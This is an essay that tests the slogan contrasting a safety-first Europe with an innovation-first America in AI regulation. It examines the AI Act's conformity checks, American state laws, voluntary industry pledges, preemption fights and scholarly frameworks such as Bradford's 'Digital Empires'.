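# Safety-First Europe and Innovation-First America: Does the Contrast in AI Regulation Hold Up?

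## What the contrast claims and where it comes from

The European Union has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, so American policy is a mixture of presidential orders, company promises, state laws and lawsuits. Politicians, lobbyists and journalists often reduce the difference to one of priorities, saying that Europe regulates AI for safety while America leaves it free for innovation.

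The blunt form of this contrast is the saying "the US innovates, Europe regulates", often with a middle clause saying that China "replicates". *Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up* (Merli, 2025), an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reported that critics sum up Europe's approach this way and cite the AI Act as their main example, but it argued that the real picture is more mixed. The more polite form contrasts a safety-first Europe with an innovation-first America, though "safety-first" can also be a reproach. Norman Lewis used it that way in *Transatlantic Tech Wars*, published in The European Conservative, where he also wrote that "Silicon Valley builds while Brussels bans".

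### From the Paris summit to the explainers of 2026

JD Vance, the US vice president, gave the contrast its clearest official statement on 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris. According to The Spectator's *Read: JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*, he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Richards of the US Chamber of Commerce praised the change of subject, noting that the earlier summits in the series, in Britain and South Korea, had concentrated on safety.

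He then set out four aims. American AI should remain the world's standard and other countries' first choice. Policy should encourage growth, because excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". AI systems should be free of ideological bias, and the technology should create jobs for American workers. He added that none of this meant that all concerns about safety "go out the window", a qualification that Hodges (2025) recorded in an otherwise admiring column, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*.

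American supporters heard a break with Europe. In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed a "full-throated rejection" of regulation built on the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty about a harm is no reason to delay guarding against it. The institute preferred "permissionless innovation", under which developers may release a product without first getting permission. Reporters drew much the same contrast without endorsing it. The Associated Press (2025) described a hands-off United States that wanted to fuel innovation and a Europe with strict rules "to ensure safety and accountability".

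Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, answered Vance at the same summit by defending Europe's competitiveness rather than safety. She accepted that AI was a race but, as Lewis quoted her, disagreed that Europe was late to it, saying it was "far from over" and pointing to public computing centres and a goal of €200 billion in AI investment.

On 10 September 2025, in the *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, von der Leyen defended a trade deal with Washington against critics who thought Europe had given too much away. She insisted that on both environmental and digital regulation, "We set our own standards. We set our own regulations." People now read those words alongside the American attack on European regulation, which came almost three months later, in December.

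That attack was a passage in the White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* (2025), which sets out the administration's foreign policy. Its chapter on Europe urges the continent "to abandon its failed focus on regulatory suffocation". It puts continental Europe's share of world GDP at 25 percent in 1990 and 14 percent today, and blames the fall partly on national and transnational regulation. The chapter does not mention AI. It criticizes European regulation in general and gives far more space to migration, free speech and national identity.

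A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU makes its own decisions, including those on "our regulatory autonomy", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *European Commission responds to US National Security Strategy* (2025). Von der Leyen answered the economic charge in the European Parliament on 17 December. She granted that Europe's share of world output was falling but, according to Reuters' *Europe must be responsible for its own security* (2025), said that the United States was on the same path. In extracts published in European Pravda's *EU defence, aid for Ukraine, US pivot* (2025), she said the larger cause was the rise of China, from 4 percent of world GDP in 1990 to 20 percent.

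By autumn 2026, news coverage routinely used the contrast. Bolt's (2026) headline on the conservative American site Townhall, *Europe Has No Frontier AI Industry — but Plenty of New AI Rules*, was a partisan version. When the heads of large AI companies signed safety pledges at the White House on 29 September, Euronews drew the same contrast from the other side in its headline, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026). Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reported that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, disagreed with the contrast because she thought Americans were reaching the same protections through courts and state law.

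Several outlets published explainers on 7 October that mostly compared methods of regulation instead of contrasting safety with innovation, and included China as a third case. Euronews' *Laws, pledges or an iron grip?* (2026) found "sharply different approaches". The explainers also disagreed about the American approach. eNCA's *US, China, EU* (2026), a piece from the news agency AFP, says President Trump's policy consists almost entirely of voluntary pledges and executive orders, while Blick's *Face aux risques de l'IA, les grandes puissances se divisent* (2026) says Washington relies on civil liability, meaning lawsuits for damages. These are quite different pictures of a country said to leave AI alone, because breaking a pledge costs a company nothing, while a lawsuit can cost it a great deal.

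### Three claims in one slogan

One problem with the slogan "the US innovates, Europe regulates" is that it compares what companies mostly do with what governments do. Lewis observed that "referees don't win football matches", but winning isn't a referee's job. What matters is whether regulation changes how companies innovate, and which companies it affects. The slogan combines claims about what each side wants, the legal means each uses, and the results.

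The claim about aims is that European lawmakers rank safety above innovation and American lawmakers do the reverse. Speeches and the stated purposes of laws are weak evidence here, because both sides profess both aims. In her September 2025 address, von der Leyen promised AI "gigafactories" and boasted of cutting companies' paperwork costs by €8 billion a year, and Vance left some room for safety in his speech. Better evidence comes from decisions that forced lawmakers to choose between the two aims, such as postponing a rule because companies complained or imposing a restriction over their objections. It also matters whose aims are in question, since a vice president's speech is good evidence about his administration, weaker evidence about Congress, and hardly any evidence about California's legislature.

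Legal texts and enforcement records can show whether European instruments bind companies more tightly than American ones. The relevant details are who has the duty, from what date, with which exemptions, who can enforce it, what the penalty is, and whether anyone has ever paid it. A fair comparison has to count American state law and court judgments alongside federal policy, and discount European provisions that do not yet apply.

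Claims about effects are the hardest to test. Rules can affect both innovation and safety, but the slogan mentions only one for each side. If European rules slow innovation, that should show up in investment, new companies and the models that European laboratories release. If they make people safer, there should be fewer or milder harms than under American rules. Testing either effect requires a comparison with what would have happened without the rules. The National Security Strategy's GDP figures lack that comparison. Europe's share of world GDP would fall from 25 to 14 percent over 35 years if its economy grew about 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the world's, and rapid growth in China would account for part of that gap whatever rules Europeans wrote. The period also begins more than three decades before the AI Act.

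One of these claims can be true while another is false. A parliament may sincerely want safety but pass a law with so many exemptions that it binds almost nobody, and a government that talks only of growth may preside over courts that hold careless companies liable. Evidence for one claim therefore doesn't establish another, yet in much of the argument since Paris, people have cited evidence about aims to opponents who are arguing about effects.

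### Four things people mean by "safety"

The other half of the trouble is the word "safety", which people in this debate use for at least four different concerns.

Product safety is the oldest kind of safety discussed here. A product is safe in this sense if it does not injure the people who use it, and governments have long applied the idea to toys, cars and medical devices. The AI equivalent of an unsafe product is a chatbot that harms a vulnerable user. In September 2026, after suicides that people linked to children's conversations with chatbots, the Commission proposed requiring companies to make AI companions safe before children use them.

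Fundamental rights are a separate matter because a system can work exactly as designed and still violate them. If a government scores its citizens on their social behaviour and withholds services from those with low scores, the harm is unequal treatment, lost privacy, or a decision that nobody can contest, rather than physical injury. European lawyers call these fundamental rights, while Americans more often call them civil rights.

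Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a very large scale, either because AI helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction or because systems become so capable that people lose control of them. This was a central concern of the first summit, in Britain in 2023, and it is what many researchers mean by "AI safety". It applies mainly to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and hardly at all to a tool that sorts job applications.

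National security overlaps with catastrophic risk, but the concern is whether hostile states and attackers obtain the technology and what they could do with it to a country's networks or armed forces. The American government has taken an active interest in this area. According to AFP, after companies released models capable of powerful cyberattacks, a presidential order of June 2026 invited, but did not require, developers to let the government examine their strongest models up to 30 days before others get access. The British government also shifted its vocabulary toward security when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

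In his speech, Vance conflates some of these. He declined to discuss "AI safety", which he called "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". That conference was largely about frontier models and their worst dangers, while the regulation he attacked mostly protects consumers and rights. Americans who object to European digital rules also often do so in the name of a right. R Street called European regulation "speech-limiting", and from that point of view a European safeguard against harmful content is itself a danger to free expression. Whether a government puts safety first may therefore have four different answers, and the two sides do not fully agree on what would count as protecting rights.

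### Who makes the rules

Law in the EU normally starts with the European Commission, the Union's executive, which has one member from each of the 27 countries and almost the sole right to propose legislation. A proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments. Each may amend the text, and both must approve the same version. Approval in the Council usually takes 55 percent of the countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. The Commission's plan for children's chatbots, for example, is only a proposal and binds nobody until the Parliament and the Council agree on it.

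The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every EU member state, unlike a directive, which sets a goal that each country must write into its own law. National authorities and the European Commission share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets the law and can strike it down.

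The American system has more places where a rule can begin. Congress makes federal law by passing a bill that the president signs, or by overriding a veto with a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A president can also issue executive orders without a new statute. These orders direct federal agencies, and can bind private companies only as far as an existing statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. A later president can easily revoke them. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 order that had required developers of the most powerful systems to share safety test results with the government.

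Agencies also work within the powers Congress has given them. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, whether or not they use AI to do it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models and works on standards, but it is not a regulator and cannot fine anyone. Each of the 50 states has its own legislature and an attorney general who can take companies to court. Judges decide private lawsuits under general principles of liability, some of which predate computers.

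### Four kinds of legal pressure

Suppose a company wants to sell a chatbot that acts as a friend to teenagers. Under before-the-fact rules, it has duties to meet before or while it sells the product. It might have to assess the risks, keep records, or build in a warning when a user talks of suicide. An inspector can penalise the company for skipping a required assessment even if no teenager has been harmed.

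After-the-fact enforcement starts from alleged harm or unlawful conduct. A family or an attorney general sues, and a court decides whether the company must pay or change its product. Whoever sues has to find the money and the evidence. But the threat of a lawsuit also works in advance, because a company that fears a large verdict has reason to test its chatbot before anyone sues. Virkkunen's argument that America is reaching the same protections depends on that deterrent being strong.

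A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a company to keep. The signatories of the September 2026 accord pledged independent audits and board-level oversight of their most advanced models. The accord has no penalties for a company that falls short, and Trump called it "morally binding". These promises may still have some legal weight, since a company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers.

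Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress passed a statute on companion chatbots that barred states from regulating them, stricter state laws would lose their force, even if the federal statute required very little of companies. Trump wants to override state AI laws, but Congress has more than once declined to pass a preemption clause, and an executive order cannot override a state law by itself. EU regulations likewise override national laws that conflict with them. The AI Act set common rules where there might otherwise have been 27 national AI laws. In Washington, the dispute is over whether to override existing state laws and whether Congress would replace them with anything.

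## The case that the divide is real

People who think the contrast is real fall into two politically opposed camps. One blames Europe for burdening a promising industry, and the other credits Europe with protecting people from that industry. Both agree that Europe binds companies with a general law while America mostly lets them go ahead.

The Trump administration blames Europe, as Vance did in Paris. Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, calls the administration's campaign against digital regulation a "crusade" waged at home as well as in Europe. Nagrath (2026), in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation*, makes the economic complaint for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. She objects that the AI Act binds any company in the world whose AI reaches European users, and that American firms, the main suppliers, therefore bear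 most of the cost.

Those who credit Europe include rights advocates, many EU lawmakers and some former American officials. Nelson, a former White House official who led work on President Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding statement of principles, wrote in *Regulating AI in the Evolving Transatlantic Landscape* that the EU had set out to protect users and keep markets fair "even at a potential cost to innovation", while the United States had favoured free markets over strict oversight. Her account nearly matches the contrast between a safety-first Europe and an innovation-first America, and she admires the European approach. She doesn't think that rules must hold back innovation, though, because she expects good ones to help people adopt new technology. Bradford (2025), a law professor at Columbia University, called the American retreat from AI governance a blow to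 people worried about the risks and a chance for Europe to lead.

When opponents agree on a description, that usually suggests it is accurate. Here their agreement is weaker evidence than the laws themselves, because both camps benefit from a stark contrast, which gives critics something to blame and admirers a model.

### Permission to sell

In *Patchwork vs Framework*, the commercial lawyers Bowen and Lölfing (2026) argue that the divide is structural. Both systems sort AI by risk, they write, but the European tiers are "gates on market access" and the American ones are "triggers for ex post enforcement", meaning enforcement after the fact. Europe treats a high-risk AI system as a product that must pass a check before anyone sells it, while America mostly judges what people do with it.

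The EU regulates AI with a method it already uses for toys, lifts and medical devices, which it calls the New Legislative Framework. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (Kaminski and Selbst, 2026) explains the framework for American lawyers. Lawmakers set essential requirements for a type of product. The manufacturer then carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that the product and the company's safety procedures meet those requirements, or in some cases hires an outside body to do it. If the product passes, the manufacturer attaches the CE mark and may sell it anywhere in the EU. National authorities monitor the market afterwards and can order a company to correct or recall a product.

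The AI Act applies this method to high-risk systems. Before selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, a company will need a system for managing risks, suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for employers, and a design that lets a person oversee the results. It will also need a plan for monitoring the software after sale.

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI. Nobody may sell a system for social scoring, or one that infers employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. These bans have applied since February 2025, and regulators generally don't have to prove that a company meant any harm.

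An American developer of the same hiring software faces no such check. Outside a few fields such as medical devices, federal law seldom requires companies to get approval before selling software, and the state AI laws that Bowen and Lölfing compared do not require it either. If the software screens out applicants because of their race, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, can step in. If the developer lied about how well the software works, the Federal Trade Commission can sue. A Texas law, in force since January 2026, forbids developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but proof that the software puts one group at a disadvantage isn't enough by itself. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, and a company gets 60 days to correct a violation if it can be fixed.

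The two methods differ most sharply over a product that cannot pass the European check. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace. Once those requirements apply, a company could not lawfully sell such an agent for use in hiring in Europe, but in most of America it could sell the agent and risk being sued.

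Still, the contrast between regulating before and after the fact is slightly too simple, because California also has a before-the-fact rule. It requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and regularly send the state assessments of catastrophic risk, but it does not require them to pass an assessment before releasing a model.

The European requirements are also easier to meet than they sound. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer does its own assessment. Kaminski and Selbst point out that if a system plays only a minor part in a decision, the developer can conclude that it poses no significant risk and avoid most of the duties, as long as it documents why. They call the whole arrangement "relatively light-touch".

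Colorado's 2024 AI law was close to a test of whether the European method could work in America. As Huq (2025) noted in *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, the law resembled the EU's, since it sorted systems by risk and imposed duties in advance, including a yearly impact assessment. In May 2026, before it had taken effect, the legislature voted to replace it with a narrower law about transparency and disclosure. Bowen and Lölfing took this as confirmation of the divide, and it does suggest that American legislators find the European method hard to sustain. But a week earlier, EU negotiators had agreed to postpone their own high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. The laws do diverge on paper, because Europe only delayed its rules while Colorado dropped its own, but the practical difference for a company selling hiring software in 2026 was much smaller.

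The EU and California differ more in their maximum penalties than in the duties they impose. Breaking one of the EU's bans can cost a company up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, and most other breaches can cost up to 3 percent. For Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, 3 percent would be about $8.5 billion. California's frontier AI law caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Regulators may never impose fines close to these limits, but companies will still take the difference into account.

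This evidence supports the claim that Europe and America use different regulatory instruments. It is much weaker evidence that their aims differ, because legislators can care a great deal about safety and still prefer lawsuits to certification, especially in a country where juries award large damages.

### A hard shell around soft standards

Kaminski and Selbst describe the AI Act as a "legal exoskeleton", with hard law on the outside and softer technical standards inside. The law imposes the duty to comply and the fines, while the standards define what compliance consists of. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" and their training data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", but lawmakers left others to work out what those phrases mean in practice.

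Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the technical standards for the AI Act, although EU law governs their work. If a company follows the finished standards, the authorities must presume that it has complied with the law, so Kaminski and Selbst expect the standards to become the real rules. It will not be clear how strict the Act is until the standards are finished.

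The National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a framework for managing AI risk in 2023. Many companies use it as a reference, but a company that ignores it breaks no federal law. The standards being written to support the EU's AI Act may turn out to have similar content, because trade rules push the European standards bodies to build on existing international standards. Engineers in Munich and Seattle could end up working through much the same checklist. The Munich firm would have to show a regulator that it had met the Act's requirements, by following the standards or in some other way, while the Seattle firm could drop the checklist at any time.

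This places the divide in legal force and leaves open whether the two sides also differ in technical substance. It also makes the divide fragile. Kaminski and Selbst warn that American and Chinese influence over technical standards, or weak drafting by the standards bodies, could gut the Act without changing its text.

Kaminski and Selbst are also sceptical that Europe puts safety first. They think it is a mistake to read the AI Act only in terms of the precautionary principle, which American lawyers tend to use to explain European regulation. Article 1 lists the working of the internal market and the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, alongside health, safety and fundamental rights. The EU began as a trading bloc, and one of the Act's functions is to let AI products move freely among its members. Kaminski and Selbst even raise the possibility that the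 EU was mainly trying to attract AI business and that protecting its citizens was a secondary goal.

Stated purposes prove little, but the lawmakers' decision on outside checks supports the same conclusion. The EU's data protection authorities asked for outside checks on high-risk systems. Lawmakers instead let most developers of systems that affect people's rights certify themselves, and kept outside checks mainly for products such as medical devices, where existing safety law already required them. If safety and rights had always come first, lawmakers would probably have done what the authorities asked.

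### Shared goals, different habits

Chhangani and Kumar (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *What drives the divide in transatlantic AI strategy?*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. They compared the Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of that July, and found broadly the same goals in both: stronger AI industries at home, technological leadership, and some control of the risks. Yet the EU had embraced binding rules, in line with its tradition of digital regulation, while American administrations of both parties had preferred voluntary frameworks and sector-by-sector oversight. They called this a "divergence in regulatory culture" and said it leads the two governments to choose different instruments even when they agree on the goal.

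Finance is one example of the divide. An American bank has some latitude in how it uses the voluntary federal framework, whereas the EU's AI Act classifies a European bank's use of AI for purposes such as credit scoring as high-risk. Guidance from the EU's securities regulator also makes company boards answerable for AI in investment services.

Part of the agreement on goals comes from the choice of documents, since both are plans for expanding an industry. "Regulatory culture" also risks being a circular explanation. If the only evidence for that culture is that Europeans prefer binding rules, it cannot explain why they prefer them.

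The Biden years support the brief's argument more firmly. Biden's officials shared many European worries about bias, privacy and surveillance, which Nelson's blueprint set out. But by her own account, the administration relied mainly on existing laws, guidelines and promises from companies, in keeping with America's traditional restraint. Biden's 2023 order on safety testing went further, but it lasted only until Trump returned to office. The legal instruments changed much less between the two presidents than American aims, which changed sharply, partly because only Congress could have passed a general AI law and it never did. The United States can evidently go without a European-style law even under a president who shares many of Europe's concerns.

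### Markets and rights

Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) makes the fullest argument that the aims differ too. It divides the digital world among a market-driven America, a state-driven China and a rights-driven Europe. *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, an essay drawn from the book, says the American model rests on the beliefs that markets produce more innovation when governments stay out and that staying out protects free speech and individual liberty. Europeans, in Bradford's account, think governments must intervene to uphold people's rights, preserve democracy and share the gains of the digital economy fairly. They therefore weigh free speech against other rights, such as dignity and privacy. Bradford writes that Americans tend to worry that governments don't understand technology, while Europeans worry more that technology companies don't understand constitutional democracy.

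Her evidence goes beyond speeches. From the 1990s, American governments kept privacy protections limited and antitrust enforcement lenient, and largely let online platforms decide what to remove. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations all urged other countries not to regulate or censor the internet. Presidents of both parties had other options, so their repeated choice of commerce and free expression is good evidence of what they wanted. In ProMarket's *Digital Empires* (2024), Bradford credited this model with nurturing technology companies but said it risked harming fundamental rights and democracy.

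Most of that record concerns social media, privacy and competition, and it predates the AI Act. Mok (2025), in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*, thinks the three-way division still matters for AI because the same three powers set the pace. But Di Stefano, reviewing the book in *Tech Companies in the Digital Wars*, observes that all three models contain markets, states and rights and weight them differently.

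Bradford also expected the American model to move towards the European one, and the two sides to stand together against Chinese digital authoritarianism. The reviewer in *Anu Bradford, Digital Empires* suspected "wishful thinking" and asked what would happen if Trump returned to office. Trump did return, and his administration attacked European regulation. This counts against Bradford's forecast but supports her claim that the two models differ.

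Huq doubts that the American model was ever so market-driven. In April 2024, under Biden, Congress ordered the Chinese owner of TikTok, one of the country's most popular apps, to sell it or face a ban, and successive administrations have restricted trade in advanced chips. Governments that simply trusted markets would not have taken either step. In *Digital Empires*, her 2025 response to reviewers, Bradford accepts some of this, acknowledging that Washington has been borrowing from China's state-driven approach. She says she had already noted the trend in the book.

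Bradford is just as worried about Europe. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, published a report on European competitiveness in 2024, and since then, she writes, the conversation in Brussels has turned from protecting digital rights to asking whether Europe's economy can bear the burden of protecting them. The Commission has shelved a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Bradford now thinks the greatest threat to the European model may be Europe's "dwindling internal commitment" to it. Her two labels fit the decades before 2023 better than the present, and if the trend continues, a real difference of aims could shrink as both sides change.

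Bradford denies that strict digital rules explain why Europe's technology industry trails America's, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

### Privacy as a right and as a promise

The firmest legal support for Bradford's account comes from constitutional tradition. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU's founding treaties, lists the protection of personal data as a right separate from respect for private life. People can enforce it through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Someone who thinks a company has misused her data can sue the company, or complain to a national authority and sue that authority if its answer doesn't satisfy her. The national court can then ask the Court of Justice how to interpret the law.

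The Court of Justice has been willing to use the Charter against the EU's own commercial interests. In 2015 and 2020, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, it struck down arrangements that the Commission had negotiated with Washington for sending personal data to the United States, although thousands of companies and a large volume of trade depended on them. The rulings are better evidence of European priorities than a politician's speech, but they concerned privacy, and the judges were interpreting a charter that politicians had written years earlier.

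American federal law gives people no comparable general right against companies. The Constitution mostly restrains the government, and federal privacy statutes cover particular fields such as health records and credit reports. Elsewhere, the main federal protection is the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair or deceptive practices. The commission can sue a shop that sells its customers' data after promising not to, but it has a much weaker case against a shop that made no promise.

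Bowen and Lölfing extend the point to AI, arguing that American rules centre on the consumer and the marketplace, while European ones protect a wider set of interests, including democratic values. That is broadly right about state AI laws and the Federal Trade Commission, but less so about employment, where federal law protects job applicants from discrimination as a matter of civil rights rather than consumer protection.

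Americans also have a strong rights tradition, centred on free speech, and the R Street Institute drew on it when it objected to European digital rules. An American who opposes a European rule because it restricts speech is not putting innovation first. The argument from constitutional tradition therefore supports a difference of aims, but the difference is over which rights matter most and whether people need them more for protection from the state or from companies.

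The AI Act fits awkwardly into Europe's rights tradition. Petit and Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, argue that it combines product safety with fundamental rights, and that this can fail because the two bodies of law work differently. A product regulator tolerates some risk and tries to keep it low, whereas a court asks whether someone has violated a right. Kaminski and Selbst find it "bizarre" that a law supposedly meant in large part to protect fundamental rights gives individuals so few of them. The Act does not create a right to sue the developer. Once the high-risk rules apply, a European who believes hiring software treated her unfairly can complain to the authorities and ask the employer for an explanation. To win damages, she will probably have to rely on older laws about data protection and discrimination, much as a rejected applicant in America would use civil rights law.

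## The case that the divide is overstated or drawn in the wrong place

Critics of the contrast think that resemblances like the one between rejected job applicants in Europe and America are common. Some say that Europe and America are closer on AI than the slogan suggests. Others accept that there are deep divisions but place them elsewhere, such as between Washington and the states or over Europe's dependence on American technology. Someone can hold both views only by arguing that the two sides are close on safety but far apart on something else.

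### Lawmakers who went to look

In December 2025, three American state legislators travelled to Paris and Brussels to discuss AI regulation with members of the European and French parliaments, European Commission staff, campaigners, entrepreneurs and researchers. The legislators were Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah, and two Democrats, Michelle Maldonado from Virginia and Michael Moore from Massachusetts. The German Marshall Fund, an American organisation that promotes cooperation with Europe, arranged the trip, and the Project Liberty Institute, a foundation, helped to pay for it.

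In the German Marshall Fund's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*, Julia Tréhu and Adrienne Goldstein, who work for the fund, describe visitors who had thought of Europe as intent on heavy-handed regulation. Many EU officials told the visitors they supported the Commission's plan to simplify its rules, which included a proposal to loosen the AI Act. Tréhu and Goldstein conclude that the slogan oversimplifies, since the US and Europe both want to protect citizens and to compete. The two sides agreed most clearly on children's safety and on "redlines", uses of AI that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

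Senator Michael Moore put it more bluntly in *State Legislators Visit Europe for AI Policy Exchange* (2025), his press release about the trip, saying "The US and the EU aren't so different." But in the same release he called the EU "steps ahead of the US when it comes to tech policy", citing its privacy law and the AI Act. He meant this as praise, but it supports the "safety-first Europe" half of the contrast.

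In May 2026, ten members of the European Parliament from nine countries made the return visit to the United States. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Animates Transatlantic Ties*, the group included a vice-president of the Parliament and members who wrote major technology laws. They heard from the US departments of Energy and State, toured a data centre in Virginia, and met investors, company founders and academics in Massachusetts.

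Americans do not share a single attitude to AI, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Making AI—and Making It Work for All*. The White House wanted companies to be free of "cumbersome regulation", while a group led by Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, wanted compulsory testing and government approval of dangerous frontier systems before release. That would go further than the AI Act, which does not require developers of general-purpose models to get government approval. Democrats also disagreed, with the governors of Michigan and Pennsylvania courting AI companies while Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez called for a halt to new data centres.

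Study tours like these can prove very little. The first lasted three days and took three of America's more than 7,000 state legislators, all of them already prominent in technology policy. No member of Congress went. The organiser describes itself as committed to the idea that the United States and Europe are stronger together, so its trip was likely to find common ground. Tréhu and Goldstein also noted that the views in their article were their own and not necessarily the delegation's. The most useful evidence is that EU officials told the visitors they wanted lighter rules, because European governments and the Parliament later acted on that wish by passing the AI Omnibus.

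### Common concerns and borrowed standards

Joseph Dunne, a research professor at George Washington University, spoke at an online conference that the university's Regulatory Studies Center co-hosted in June 2026. According to *How Wide is the Atlantic?* (Gundani-Charumbira, 2026), he said that the EU and the US both built their AI policy on the concern that systems should be trustworthy, safe and competitive. Both set up a safety body and relied on technical standards. As a result, in Gundani-Charumbira's summary, America's voluntary federal framework for AI risk and the EU's AI Act are now more alike than they are in conflict.

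One reason for the similarity is that both sides borrowed from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. The American framework builds on the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, and the AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's.

Dunne also pointed to American states that have begun to pass laws resembling Europe's. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) counted nearly 1,200 state bills on AI and 150 that had become law. He thought three of the laws on frontier models, from California, New York and Illinois, looked like a deliberately coordinated set.

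He acknowledged that after the common start, Europe legislated to protect rights while America left matters to the market and the courts. His case for convergence therefore covers aims and the content of standards, but not legal force. The two safety bodies are his weakest parallel, because only the AI Office has powers over companies.

Nicoletta Rangone, a professor of administrative law at LUMSA University in Rome, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Paradoxes of the European Union's AI Regulation* that both systems also face the difficulty of keeping rules coherent across many authorities. EU countries have chosen different kinds of bodies to supervise the AI Act. Those in Italy, Spain and Ireland are open to government influence, while Lithuania and Luxembourg, among others, chose independent ones. Some specialise in telecommunications and others in data or consumer protection, so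 they may well interpret the same article differently. A company selling across Europe could face some of the inconsistency that companies already face across American states, though a single text would apply throughout the EU.

Harcourt, Radaelli and Trein (2026), in *A question of style?*, go further and judge the American approach "more stringent in practice" because it is easier to enforce. They describe the AI Act as an attempt to anticipate risks with one comprehensive set of rules, which makes it hard to adapt. American legislators tend to act on particular risks once those are clearly present, state by state or sector by sector. Their judgment may be true of 2026, but it compares American laws already in force with European rules that largely do not apply yet. If national authorities enforce the AI Act's high-risk rules vigorously once they take effect, the ranking could reverse.

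### Engler's comparison, three years on

The idea that the two sides agree on principles predates the slogan's recent popularity. In February 2022, *The EU and U.S. are starting to align on AI regulation*, a commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, found the Biden administration's new appointments and regulatory plans promising. Alex Engler, then a Brookings fellow, gave a much more qualified verdict in April 2023.

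In Brookings' *The EU and U.S. diverge on AI regulation*, Engler found "near perfect overlap" between the principles in Biden's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, the voluntary federal framework and the draft AI Act. All three called for AI to be accurate, safe, secure, free of discrimination, transparent, explainable and respectful of privacy.

In the actual rules, however, Engler saw "far more areas of divergence than convergence", because the EU covered more uses of AI and had more binding rules for each. He compared European and American policy for eight kinds of AI and listed no American policy for four of them: customer-service chatbots, social media feeds, the ranking of goods in online shops, and generative models. He noted that American agencies might have to bring novel lawsuits without clear authority over algorithms, while European regulators would have powers to investigate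 and fine.

Engler still thought diplomacy could narrow the gap. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council, set up in 2021, published a plan in December 2022 to agree on terminology, share methods for measuring how trustworthy AI is, and track harmful incidents together. He recommended that American agencies finish their plans for regulating AI, and that the EU allow more flexibility in applying the AI Act to different sectors.

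Washington and Brussels agree less on principles than they did in 2023. The council's ministers met for the sixth time in April 2024, and the council fell idle after Trump returned to office. His administration abandoned Biden's blueprint and, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the voluntary federal framework.

But the gap in binding rules has narrowed from both sides. American states have passed laws in some of the areas Engler left blank, notably chatbots and frontier models. The EU adopted the AI Act but then postponed its rules for high-risk systems, which Engler had considered the Act's most far-reaching part. The Commission also dropped the liability directive that he had expected to play an important role.

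Europe and the United States could become more alike because both protect people less, which few supporters of convergence wanted. *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, a commentary from the German Green Party's Heinrich Böll Foundation, treats the proposed European delay and Trump's attack on state laws as parts of one trend. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank on international affairs, warned that Europe could give up democratic safeguards without fixing what actually holds back its AI industry.

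### Washington against the states

Critics who accept that deep divisions exist usually start with those inside the United States. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* reports a similar complaint about Bradford's labels for America, Europe and China. Wenlong Li (2026) argued that such labels miss how complicated each system is internally and how quickly it changes.

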